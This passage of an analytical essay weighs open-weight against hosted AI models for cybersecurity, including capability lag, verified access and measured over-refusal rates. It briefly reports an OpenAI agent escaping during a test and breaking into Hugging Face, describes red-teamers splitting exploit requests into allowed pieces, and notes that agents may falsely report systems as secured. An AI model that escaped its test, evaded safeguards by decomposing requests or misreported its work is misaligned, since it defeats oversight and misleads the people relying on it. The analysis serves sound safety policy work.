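The main objection to this view is that criminals get the same protection from providers as other users. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer, but Zhipu AI can't do that with GLM-5.2 because the copies are on other people's machines. The model will stay available even if somebody discovers that it is unusually good at something very harmful. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 rivals hosted models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and costs roughly half as much to run, and security researchers worry that it makes automated attacks cheaper and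 easier. Any refusals built into the model offer limited protection, since people can quickly remove them from released weights.

Delangue answers that attackers already use AI agents and "obviously don't respect any guardrails", so defenders need the same capabilities, and open models are the fastest way to provide them. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* adds that smaller, cheaper open models can match frontier ones when they run inside a more sophisticated *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees and does. If so, restrictions on the best hosted models mostly limit people who obey rules, since attackers can get similar capabilities from open models.

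The break-in at Hugging Face is weaker support for this than it first seemed, because the intruder was OpenAI's own agent, which had escaped during a test, and not a criminal with downloaded weights. More importantly, the argument that attackers already have a capability is a good one against restricting a model no better than those already free to download, but it can't justify releasing the weights of a model that does something new, since attackers don't have that capability until the release.

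Defenders of open weights need to show that new capabilities help defence more than attack. Zhipu AI calls openly available defensive tools an "open shield". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. If the count is right, it is evidence of defensive value. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and an attacker could use the same model to search for flaws.

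An older answer, given by Howard (2023) in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, is that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power. Howard also argued that the balance between defending society and helping society defend itself is delicate. People who hold this view can admit that open weights will help some criminals and still prefer that to a few companies or governments deciding who may use the best tools. Evidence about misuse could change how much harm they expect from open weights, but many of them would accept quite a lot.

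### Open weights with the refusals left in

Hartford wanted to remove refusals from models that people run themselves, but he called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public services to resist dangerous questions. Many other supporters of open weights don't ask for that removal. Ng wants models to refuse some requests. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Talos is willing to use models without refusals, but it wants safeguards around them that the organisation controls.

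Neither Hugging Face nor Ng's team reported having to alter a model to do its work. Like the hospital analyst, they could use ordinary open-weight models instead of uncensored ones.

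## The case for strict limits even if some users leave

A provider can decide to keep its safeguards even though it knows they drive away lawful customers. Anthropic has come close to taking this position in cybersecurity. It wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the models it offers to everybody "have conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". These safeguards are meant to limit what malicious people can do with the models. Anthropic is still trying to reduce false alarms on secure coding, so it doesn't regard every lost user as acceptable. But it deliberately blocks some legitimate work. In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, it describes penetration testing and similar activities as routine work for security professionals, and expects to block them "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

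Supporters of strict limits can also support verified access, as Anthropic does. They disagree with people who want to compete on convenience about what to do when users leave. If a tenth of a provider's security customers moved to open-weight models, those people would take that as a reason to loosen the default safeguards, but supporters of strict limits would do so only if the safeguards had also stopped protecting anybody.

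The argument starts from who is harmed by each kind of mistake. A lawful user who is wrongly blocked loses time and perhaps takes her work elsewhere, while a criminal who gets through harms people who had no say in the matter. The harm from one missed attack could plausibly outweigh the harm from thousands of interrupted tasks.

Criminals can switch to another model too, so blocking them achieves something only if the alternative is worse or takes longer to use. But if open-weight models are much weaker than hosted ones, a blocked defender loses as much capability as a blocked attacker. The case for strict limits therefore depends on open-weight models lagging by enough to matter and on providers being able to help defenders while still blocking attackers.

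### Treating defenders differently

*Structured access* means keeping a model on its provider's computers and controlling who can use it and how, instead of releasing the weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer who releases the weights gives up this control permanently.

*Differential access* adds the view that defenders should receive powerful capabilities earlier than everyone else, or with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had comparable models.

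Strict defaults look much better when combined with a program like this, because many defenders can still get help with dual-use requests that are blocked by default. Without the program, a block takes the same help away from defenders and attackers, and the provider has to hope that attackers needed it more. Even with it, lawful users lose help if they don't qualify, can't wait or don't want to identify themselves. Some of them will probably be people whom nobody else is protecting, such as the volunteer maintainer of a small but widely used piece of software.

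Even a developer of open-weight models can briefly use differential access. Axios reported that Zhipu AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners the model in the meantime.

### How far behind open-weight models are

To estimate the gap between open-weight and hosted models, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find the first hosted model that did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

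Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. An open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so the result depends on the date of measurement. Comparing models on their release days avoids this problem but doesn't show a steady trend. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

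The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored 160, between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. Claude Mythos Preview, also released in April, scored 165. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

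AISI had earlier estimated the lag at four to seven months for two older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the lag shrank and then grew.

AISI's range also comes from testing two kinds of task. On short exercises that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months before it. On a simulated break-in to a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of that kind. If the difference is real, though, it strengthens the case for strict limits, because attackers would be furthest behind on long attacks that a model carries out alone.

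Results on individual hacking tests are more mixed. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws, and Axios reported that this beat the hosted models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But both hosted models did better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working exploits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's successor might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at developing exploits, judging by early benchmark data cited in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026).

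An attacker who only wants to find known flaws would therefore lose little by using GLM-5.3 instead of those two hosted models. Strict limits on finding such flaws would mostly inconvenience defenders. The case for limits on developing exploits is stronger because the hosted models still had a lead there.

Test scores don't reflect the lower cost of running open-weight models or the limits of an attacker's hardware. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, which would make up for some of its weakness unless it got stuck at the same step every time. But an attacker who insists on using his own computer may have to settle for a less capable model. According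 to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best models that fit on consumer hardware in 2025 performed as well as frontier models from up to a year earlier.

### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model without the safeguards. The value of this time depends on how quickly defenders work.

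Suppose that defenders with a new model can fix 100 serious flaws a month and that open-weight models are six months behind. If the safeguards hold, defenders can fix 600 flaws before attackers catch up. Now suppose that the same safeguards also block half the defenders. They fix only 300, which is what they would have managed with full access and a three-month lead. A provider could waste much of the lead by being too strict with the people who are supposed to use it. (These numbers are invented, and real flaws differ enormously in importance.)

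Experience with Mythos Preview suggests that fixing vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them. Anthropic (2026) started a new program in October to help secure critical infrastructure and open-source software, and wrote then that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". By then the release of GLM-5.3 had largely ended the head start on Mythos Preview's level of ability. Software makers also have to get their fixes to users faster, as Ament and colleagues argue.

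*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) overstated the case in June by arguing that freely available models had caught up with the frontier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out that month, to be "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The argument has held up fairly well for Mythos Preview itself, since GLM-5.3 came within five points of it on Epoch AI's index. But hosted models had advanced by then, so strict limits could still protect the capabilities of the newer models.

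This suggests that a supporter of strict limits should keep them strict for whatever is new and gradually loosen the rest. Anthropic's framework for judging jailbreaks works roughly this way. It rates a jailbreak partly by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what his existing tools allow. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

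Anthropic applies similar reasoning to ordinary requests. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable find and fix it too. A provider that followed this rule consistently would have to loosen its safeguards with each major open-weight release. If open-weight models caught up completely, the provider would have little left to block on these grounds. It could still watch and ban users, but that is a reason to want people on its service, which favours looser limits.

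A persistent gap may not be enough, however, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for his target. If a free model can already break into most small businesses, a hosted model that is six months ahead adds little to what he can do to them. That lead might still matter a great deal against a well-defended bank or power company. The case for strict limits may therefore weaken for ordinary crime well before it does for the most serious attacks, even if the lag stays the same.

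### What attackers choose

If strict limits work, blocked attackers should be settling for weaker models, and there is some evidence that they are. *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Russian for "Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse"; Antipov, 2026) summarises a June 2026 report by the security company ReliaQuest on how criminals use AI. According to the report, leading hosted models interrupted attacks partway through, and criminals couldn't reliably get round the restrictions. They were moving to uncensored open models, including Hartford's Dolphin and versions of Qwen and Mistral. These gave worse results but behaved more predictably, and no provider could end the session.

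This is also displacement, and supporters of strict limits would welcome it. The criminals gave up quality to get reliability. But Antipov doesn't say how many moved, or how much less damage they did afterwards. ReliaQuest also sells security services, so it has a reason to draw attention to the threat, though a less obvious reason to exaggerate how well AI companies' safeguards work.

Criminals seem to care about convenience too. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude jailbreaks* (Markovic, 2026) describes an uncensored service called Luciferus, which researchers at the security company Sophos found advertised on a hacking forum in August. The advertisement listed subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website charged $22 to $47.14. The seller claimed the model was proprietary. Sophos couldn't confirm this and thought, with low confidence,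 that the service was built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

If Sophos is right, the seller is charging for something customers could largely get for free. Either some criminals find it hard to set up a model themselves, or the seller expects them to. Small obstacles might therefore stop some of them, which supports the case for strict limits. But a service like this also lowers those obstacles for anyone willing to pay, and a single advertisement doesn't show how many people subscribed.

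Newer open models may remove the need for such services. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that after GLM-5.2 came out in June, criminals on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get it to help with hacking. An analyst at Halcyon, another security company, told Axios that attackers could now make their own versions of the tools they used to buy.

Baker also said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs researchers had seen in use weren't very good, and that attackers' skill hadn't caught up with their ambitions. Access to the best model may therefore matter less than it seems, because most criminals wouldn't know how to use it, or it may matter more, because a better model can supply the skill they lack. The second reading seems more likely for models that can carry out much of an attack by themselves, but Baker's remarks aren't enough to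 tell which is right.

Blocking attackers also means that a provider can no longer watch or ban those who move to models on their own machines. Strict limits therefore reduce the chances of catching some criminals, but leave them with worse tools.

### An invented ledger of harm

The considerations so far conflict, and a small calculation can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 1,000 people use uncensored models and 50 of them are malicious. A provider then improves lawful access through a verified access program, which draws away 400 of the lawful users and none of the malicious ones. Two of the 400 approved accounts end up misused, perhaps because somebody steals a password or an employee abuses their access. Before the provider shuts it down, each misused account does five times as much harm as a malicious user of an uncensored model, because the hosted model is more capable.

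One malicious user of an uncensored model is assumed to do 1 unit of harm. The variable s is the fraction by which the harm done by those 50 people falls because fewer others use uncensored models.

| Source of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50 malicious users of uncensored models | 50 | 50 × (1 − s) |
| 2 misused approved accounts | 0 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Total | 50 | 60 − 50s |

Total harm falls only if s is more than 20%. If 400 lawful users leave and this has no effect on the criminals, harm rises from 50 to 60, even though 40% fewer people use uncensored models.

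The criminals might do less harm if the community were smaller, because it might produce fewer altered models, test them less and give newcomers less help. Websites might also find it easier to remove the models if fewer lawful users would complain. But 20% less harm is a lot to expect from this, because the existing models would still be available and a few enthusiasts can make new ones for everybody.

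Attackers may not depend much on uncensored models. AISI tested recent open-weight models and found that their safeguards barely got in the way. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Making uncensored models scarce won't hinder an attacker who can use an ordinary open-weight model.

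The result depends heavily on how much harm the two misused accounts do. If each did only twice as much harm as a malicious user of an uncensored model, because the provider caught it sooner, s would have to exceed 8%. At ten times the harm, s would have to exceed 40%. A narrower capability gap should reduce this multiple, so it makes verified access safer while weakening the case for strict defaults.

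The number of members also matters, because users who were content with the default hosted model will join, and some of their accounts may be misused. If the program has 2,000 approved accounts and the same share is misused, ten misused accounts will do 50 units of harm, as much as all 50 criminals did at the start. Total harm then can't fall even if all the criminals give up. The program would have to be justified by the good its members do.

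That good is missing from the ledger, and it could easily be the largest item. Four hundred people with a better model might fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have exploited, including criminals who never used AI. If their work prevented more than 10 units of harm, total harm would fall even if s were zero. This is perhaps the best reply to supporters of strict limits who use the ledger to argue against verified access.

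Under the same assumptions, the case for loosening the default safeguards for everybody is much weaker. Suppose that five of the 50 criminals switch to the hosted model and do five times as much harm there. Those five cause 25 units of harm and the other 45 cause one unit each, so the total rises to 70. To offset this, the lawful users would have to prevent twice as much harm as under verified access. They might, since more of them would have access, but the provider would no longer be checking who they were.

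Nobody has published a direct measurement of any of these quantities. People can count uncensored models' downloads and the malicious applications built on them, but not malicious users. The figure of 400 people switching is a guess. The capability studies compare models' test scores, and no accepted method converts a six-month lag into a multiple of harm. s may be the hardest to measure, because it would require knowing what criminals would have done if fewer other people had used the same models. The misuse rate should be the easiest, because OpenAI and Anthropic know how many accounts they have approved and how many of those they have closed for misuse. Their counts would miss some cases, but even a rough figure would help show whether two in 400 is too high or too low.

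## How often hosted models refuse legitimate requests

In the worked example, a user left her hosted model once it refused more than about 18% of her requests. Measured refusal rates range from a few hundredths of a percent to over 40%, and much of that variation depends on which requests the researchers counted. Someone who drafts emails and plans holidays may rarely see a wrongful refusal, while a toxicologist using the same model may see them throughout the day.

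### How researchers measure over-refusal

Models that learn to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program. Tests of over-refusal use large sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, like this one.

XSTest, an early set, has 250 handwritten safe prompts. Its makers found that models that refused were mostly reacting to particular words. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). Researchers often use only part of these sets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, kept 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, so OR-Bench scores in two papers may be based on different prompts.

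Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. OR-Bench sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from one to five, where a one is a full answer, a two leaves out key details or offers a safe alternative, and a five refuses even related safe requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. The rule can change the measured refusal rate a lot. *Defensive Refusal Bias* counted vague advice without usable detail as a refusal, so its overall refusal rate of 12.2% would have been lower under a narrower rule.

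The simplest way to apply the rule to thousands of responses is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This can work well. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 responses that a filter of this kind had flagged and found that 63 were refusals. The other four were long answers with such a phrase in the middle. But phrase matching can also mislead. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared it with the verdicts of two AI judges. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. It undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model refuses in a more conversational style.

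A low over-refusal rate means little on its own, since a model that answers everything would score zero. Researchers therefore test the same models on harmful prompts as well. *AOR-Bench* (2026) does this for models that take spoken requests, and finds that some of them do badly on both. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless requests. (Every model in that study refused less when it also got a written description of the background.)

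An over-refusal, as defined earlier, is a refusal of something the provider's own rules allow. But the people who build a test set decide for themselves what is harmless, so some of the refusals they count may be ones the provider intended. A blocked user loses the same amount of time either way, but better engineering can fix only the unintended refusals, and the provider would have to change its rules to remove the rest.

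### Results for current models

Jordan ran ten public test sets on six hosted models in August 2026, sending each prompt once. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused in four of them. The first three sets contain prompts that their makers labelled benign, and the fourth, HarmBench, contains harmful prompts.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
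| Claude Opus 5, with its classifier | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to show differences between these models, but OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench, and the newer FalseReject still do. Haiku 4.5 refuses the most requests on both, and also on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. Gemini 3 Flash refuses few harmless requests but also lets through more harmful ones. Models that refuse fewer harmless requests don't always let through more harmful ones, however. Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini refuse almost the same share of HarmBench, but Opus 5's refusal rate on FalseReject is eight percentage points lower.

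The figures for Opus 5 count both refusals the model wrote and requests a safety classifier stopped. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the refusals came from the classifier. Across all 7,664 prompts in the study, the classifier and the model each accounted for almost exactly half of the refusals. The table leaves out classifier blocks for the other models, which had far fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146, and if many of those were on harmful prompts, its true HarmBench figure would be higher than 71.2%.

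Jordan counted a response as a written refusal only if both judges agreed. In a hand check of 100 responses, chosen partly because they were hard to judge, most of the judges' mistakes were answers mislabeled as refusals. The table might therefore slightly overstate how often these models refuse.

Anthropic reports much lower refusal rates in its own tests. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, the company measured the model's refusal rate on benign requests at 0.06%, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also describes Opus 5 as having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Its much higher rate on FalseReject, 28.7%, reflects both its classifier and the choice of prompts. Without the classifier, Opus 5 has the second-lowest rate on FalseReject, at 15.7%. Anthropic also reports very low over-refusal in areas such as user wellbeing and bias for the model that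 underlies Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5's users mostly complained about its classifiers.

Newer models don't always refuse fewer legitimate requests. On security-related coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Refusals in real traffic

To find out how often refusals occur in practice, a provider has to look at real user requests, because the questions in OR-Bench-Hard aren't typical of everyday use.

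Anthropic has measured how often its constitutional classifiers refuse production traffic. It trains them from a written list of what to allow and what to block, and the ones measured cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused 0.38% of traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a successor on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It ran as a *shadow deployment*, making decisions without acting on them, and would have refused 0.05% of requests.

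The new design may account for only a small part of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so most of the improvement could have come from something else, such as different traffic or a different threshold for blocking. But the newer system needed only about a thirtieth of the computing power, which matters to a provider that has to run it on every request.

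The 0.05% figure from traffic and the 23.6% from OR-Bench-Hard measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the test exaggerates the problem about 500 times. The test measures how often a service refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. The traffic figure also depends on how rarely people make such requests. If one request in 1,000 were about virology and the classifier blocked half of them, that alone would produce a refusal rate of 0.05%, and virologists would find the service close to useless.

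The traffic figure also includes any harmful requests that the classifier was right to stop, so it isn't a rate of mistakes. But it leaves out refusals written by the model and blocks by classifiers for other subjects, such as cybersecurity. A provider's refusal rate also falls when users adapt to refusals. For example, an analyst who has learned that a hosted model won't discuss malware may stop asking, or send those questions to a model on her own machine.

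Even two traffic figures can be hard to compare. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That is up to a hundred times the 0.05% figure, but a session can contain dozens of requests. Fable 5's classifiers also covered much more, including cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and they usually sent the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

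### Specialist fields

Classifiers wrongly flag more questions when the science is harder. The original constitutional classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level questions. A working chemist's questions are presumably more like those in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited ability. If that is right, these mistakes should become less common as classifiers improve.

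In biology, *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screened toxin and benign sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the benign sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. Opus 4.8 refused a similar share of the toxins, 76.4%, but only 6.6% of the benign sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused nothing. The difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 suggests that a model can refuse about one-sixth as many legitimate requests while staying nearly as cautious about dangerous material. However, refusing to examine a toxin may not be the right response for a screening tool.

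The most detailed evidence from security is *Defensive Refusal Bias*. Its 2,390 prompts came from students who were defending live systems against professional attackers in a national competition, so every request was legitimate. Refusals were very uneven across tasks:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
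| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the tasks, because the study didn't use matched pairs of prompts with and without the words. Such keywords were poor predictors of refusals, much worse than the prompt's overall meaning. This suggests that models have learned to avoid a whole subject area in which defenders have to work.

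Models refused more often when users said they were authorized. They refused 21.8% of requests in which the user mentioned being on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, and 11.6% of the others. Removing those statements from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%, so the statements seem to have caused most of the difference. People who write jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse.

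All three models in that study date from 2024, and current ones may not behave the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which Anthropic counts against the model. The paradox could still exist in some newer models, though. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found something similar in criminal law, where prompts that invoked legal authority increased refusals. Those were small models running on an organisation's own machines, so moving off a hosted service doesn't necessarily solve the problem if the refusals are still in the weights.

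Comparisons for the newest hosted models are mostly between one product and another. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 also lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Having the source code is a sensible proxy for intent, but the rule also blocks defenders who have to check a supplier's software without seeing its code.

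### Refusals and the group a prompt mentions

Refusals may also depend on whom a request is about. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted prompts from an existing dataset into 800 templates for hostile requests, such as an essay on why members of some group shouldn't hold important jobs. They filled in each template with each of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

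On average across the models, prompts about Mexicans, transgender people and Jews drew the most refusals within their categories, and prompts about Americans, Canadians, the French, men, women and Taoists drew the fewest. Most of these differences were statistically significant, though GPT-4o showed no clear difference by gender.

These prompts were harmful, so a high refusal rate here means better protection for the group and is only indirect evidence about over-refusal. If naming a group makes a model more likely to refuse a hostile request, it might also make the model more likely to refuse a harmless one. Somebody writing a history of antisemitism or a leaflet for a transgender health clinic would then get more refusals than somebody writing about Canadians. This seems to me only a plausible hypothesis worth testing on harmless prompts, and the models in the study are two years old.

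### How small rates add up

A refusal rate of 2% per request sounds tolerable. But people use hosted models for long sessions, and one refusal can interrupt the whole piece of work. If each request has the same chance p of a false block, and the blocks are independent, then the chance of at least one in a session of n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each legitimate request has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance that all 50 requests in a session get through is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. About 64% of such sessions therefore contain at least one false block.

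| False blocks per request | 10 requests | 50 requests | 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

Cutting the rate from 2% to 0.2% therefore changes a 50-request session from usually interrupted to usually uninterrupted. By the same formula, if Fable 5's sessions had 50 requests each, safeguards that triggered in 5% of them would be triggering on about 0.1% of requests.

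The last column matters most for AI agents, which can make hundreds of requests in one job. A person can rephrase a refused request, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that an agent may fail silently and report that it has secured a system when it hasn't.

Real refusals aren't independent, however. When Jordan asked the refused harmless questions four more times, most got the same response each time, so retrying usually didn't help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that refused prompts tend to be similar in meaning. A user's requests in a session are usually about one subject, so one refusal is likely to be followed by another.

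This changes which users are affected. Suppose 5% of sessions are about malware, and the service refuses 40% of requests in those sessions and none elsewhere. The average refusal rate is still 2%, but only 5% of sessions have any refusals, with about 20 each, instead of 64% having one or two. Most users would never notice a problem, but the malware analysts would leave. This second pattern is worse for displacement, because a user who hits 20 refusals an hour has much more reason to set up another model than a user who hits one a day.

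### Remedies that need no identity check

The most direct remedy is to block fewer legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow benign uses, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms should notice the difference, but requests from people working in virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to the weaker model because Anthropic means to block those requests.

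Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, so it may miss some. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test while blocking less defensive work than before. They might still have become slightly worse at catching harmful requests, because the test had no examples hard enough to reveal a decline.

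Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5. He thought this a great trade for anyone who "can live with 99% instead of 100%", and noted little change in how well the safeguards resisted attacks. The classifiers for OpenAI's Sol never triggered on that benchmark. The trade is presumably safer on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, because a harmful request that the classifiers miss does less damage with a weaker model.

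Better design can sometimes reduce refusals and improve security at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues' system first runs a check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads only to a second look. People paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. One weakness is too few for a precise rate, and the attackers' tasks and rewards changed between tests, but there is no sign that fewer refusals made the system easier to break.

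#### Partial answers

A provider can also make each refusal less disruptive for the user, for example by answering the safe part of the request. Jordan took 265 harmless or borderline requests that models had sometimes refused, all for something usable such as code or instructions, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of them. So in nearly every case, the model could have given the user a useful explanation without being asked for one.

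OpenAI's safe-completion training aims at roughly this by having the model judge the content of its answer instead of guessing the user's intent. That is enough for the hospital analyst, who doesn't need a working copy of the malware. But someone testing whether a patch stops an exploit needs the exploit itself, and an explanation of it may be almost useless to them.

The risk is that individually safe answers can add up to something unsafe. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's policy allows. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, so the breaks were of limited use in this case. But an attacker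 who combines partial answers with their own skill or an open-weight model's help might get further.

#### Sending the request to a weaker model

Fable 5 has used this approach from the start. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on a test called Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that roughly 15% of tasks were diverted. Those tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point gap isn't purely the effect of switching models.

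Having a weaker model answer flagged requests reduces safety little, as long as that model is safe enough to answer them. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, its classifiers fired so consistently that the company considers Fable 5.1 no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8. The weaker model needs its own safeguards, and some requests will still get no answer.

#### Clear notices and appeals

Older models mostly refused with a fixed sentence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. Newer models tend to vary the wording and give a reason. A reason can save time by helping the user decide whether to rephrase, try another model or give up. But it can also turn into a lecture, which would probably annoy a professional who knows her request is legitimate.

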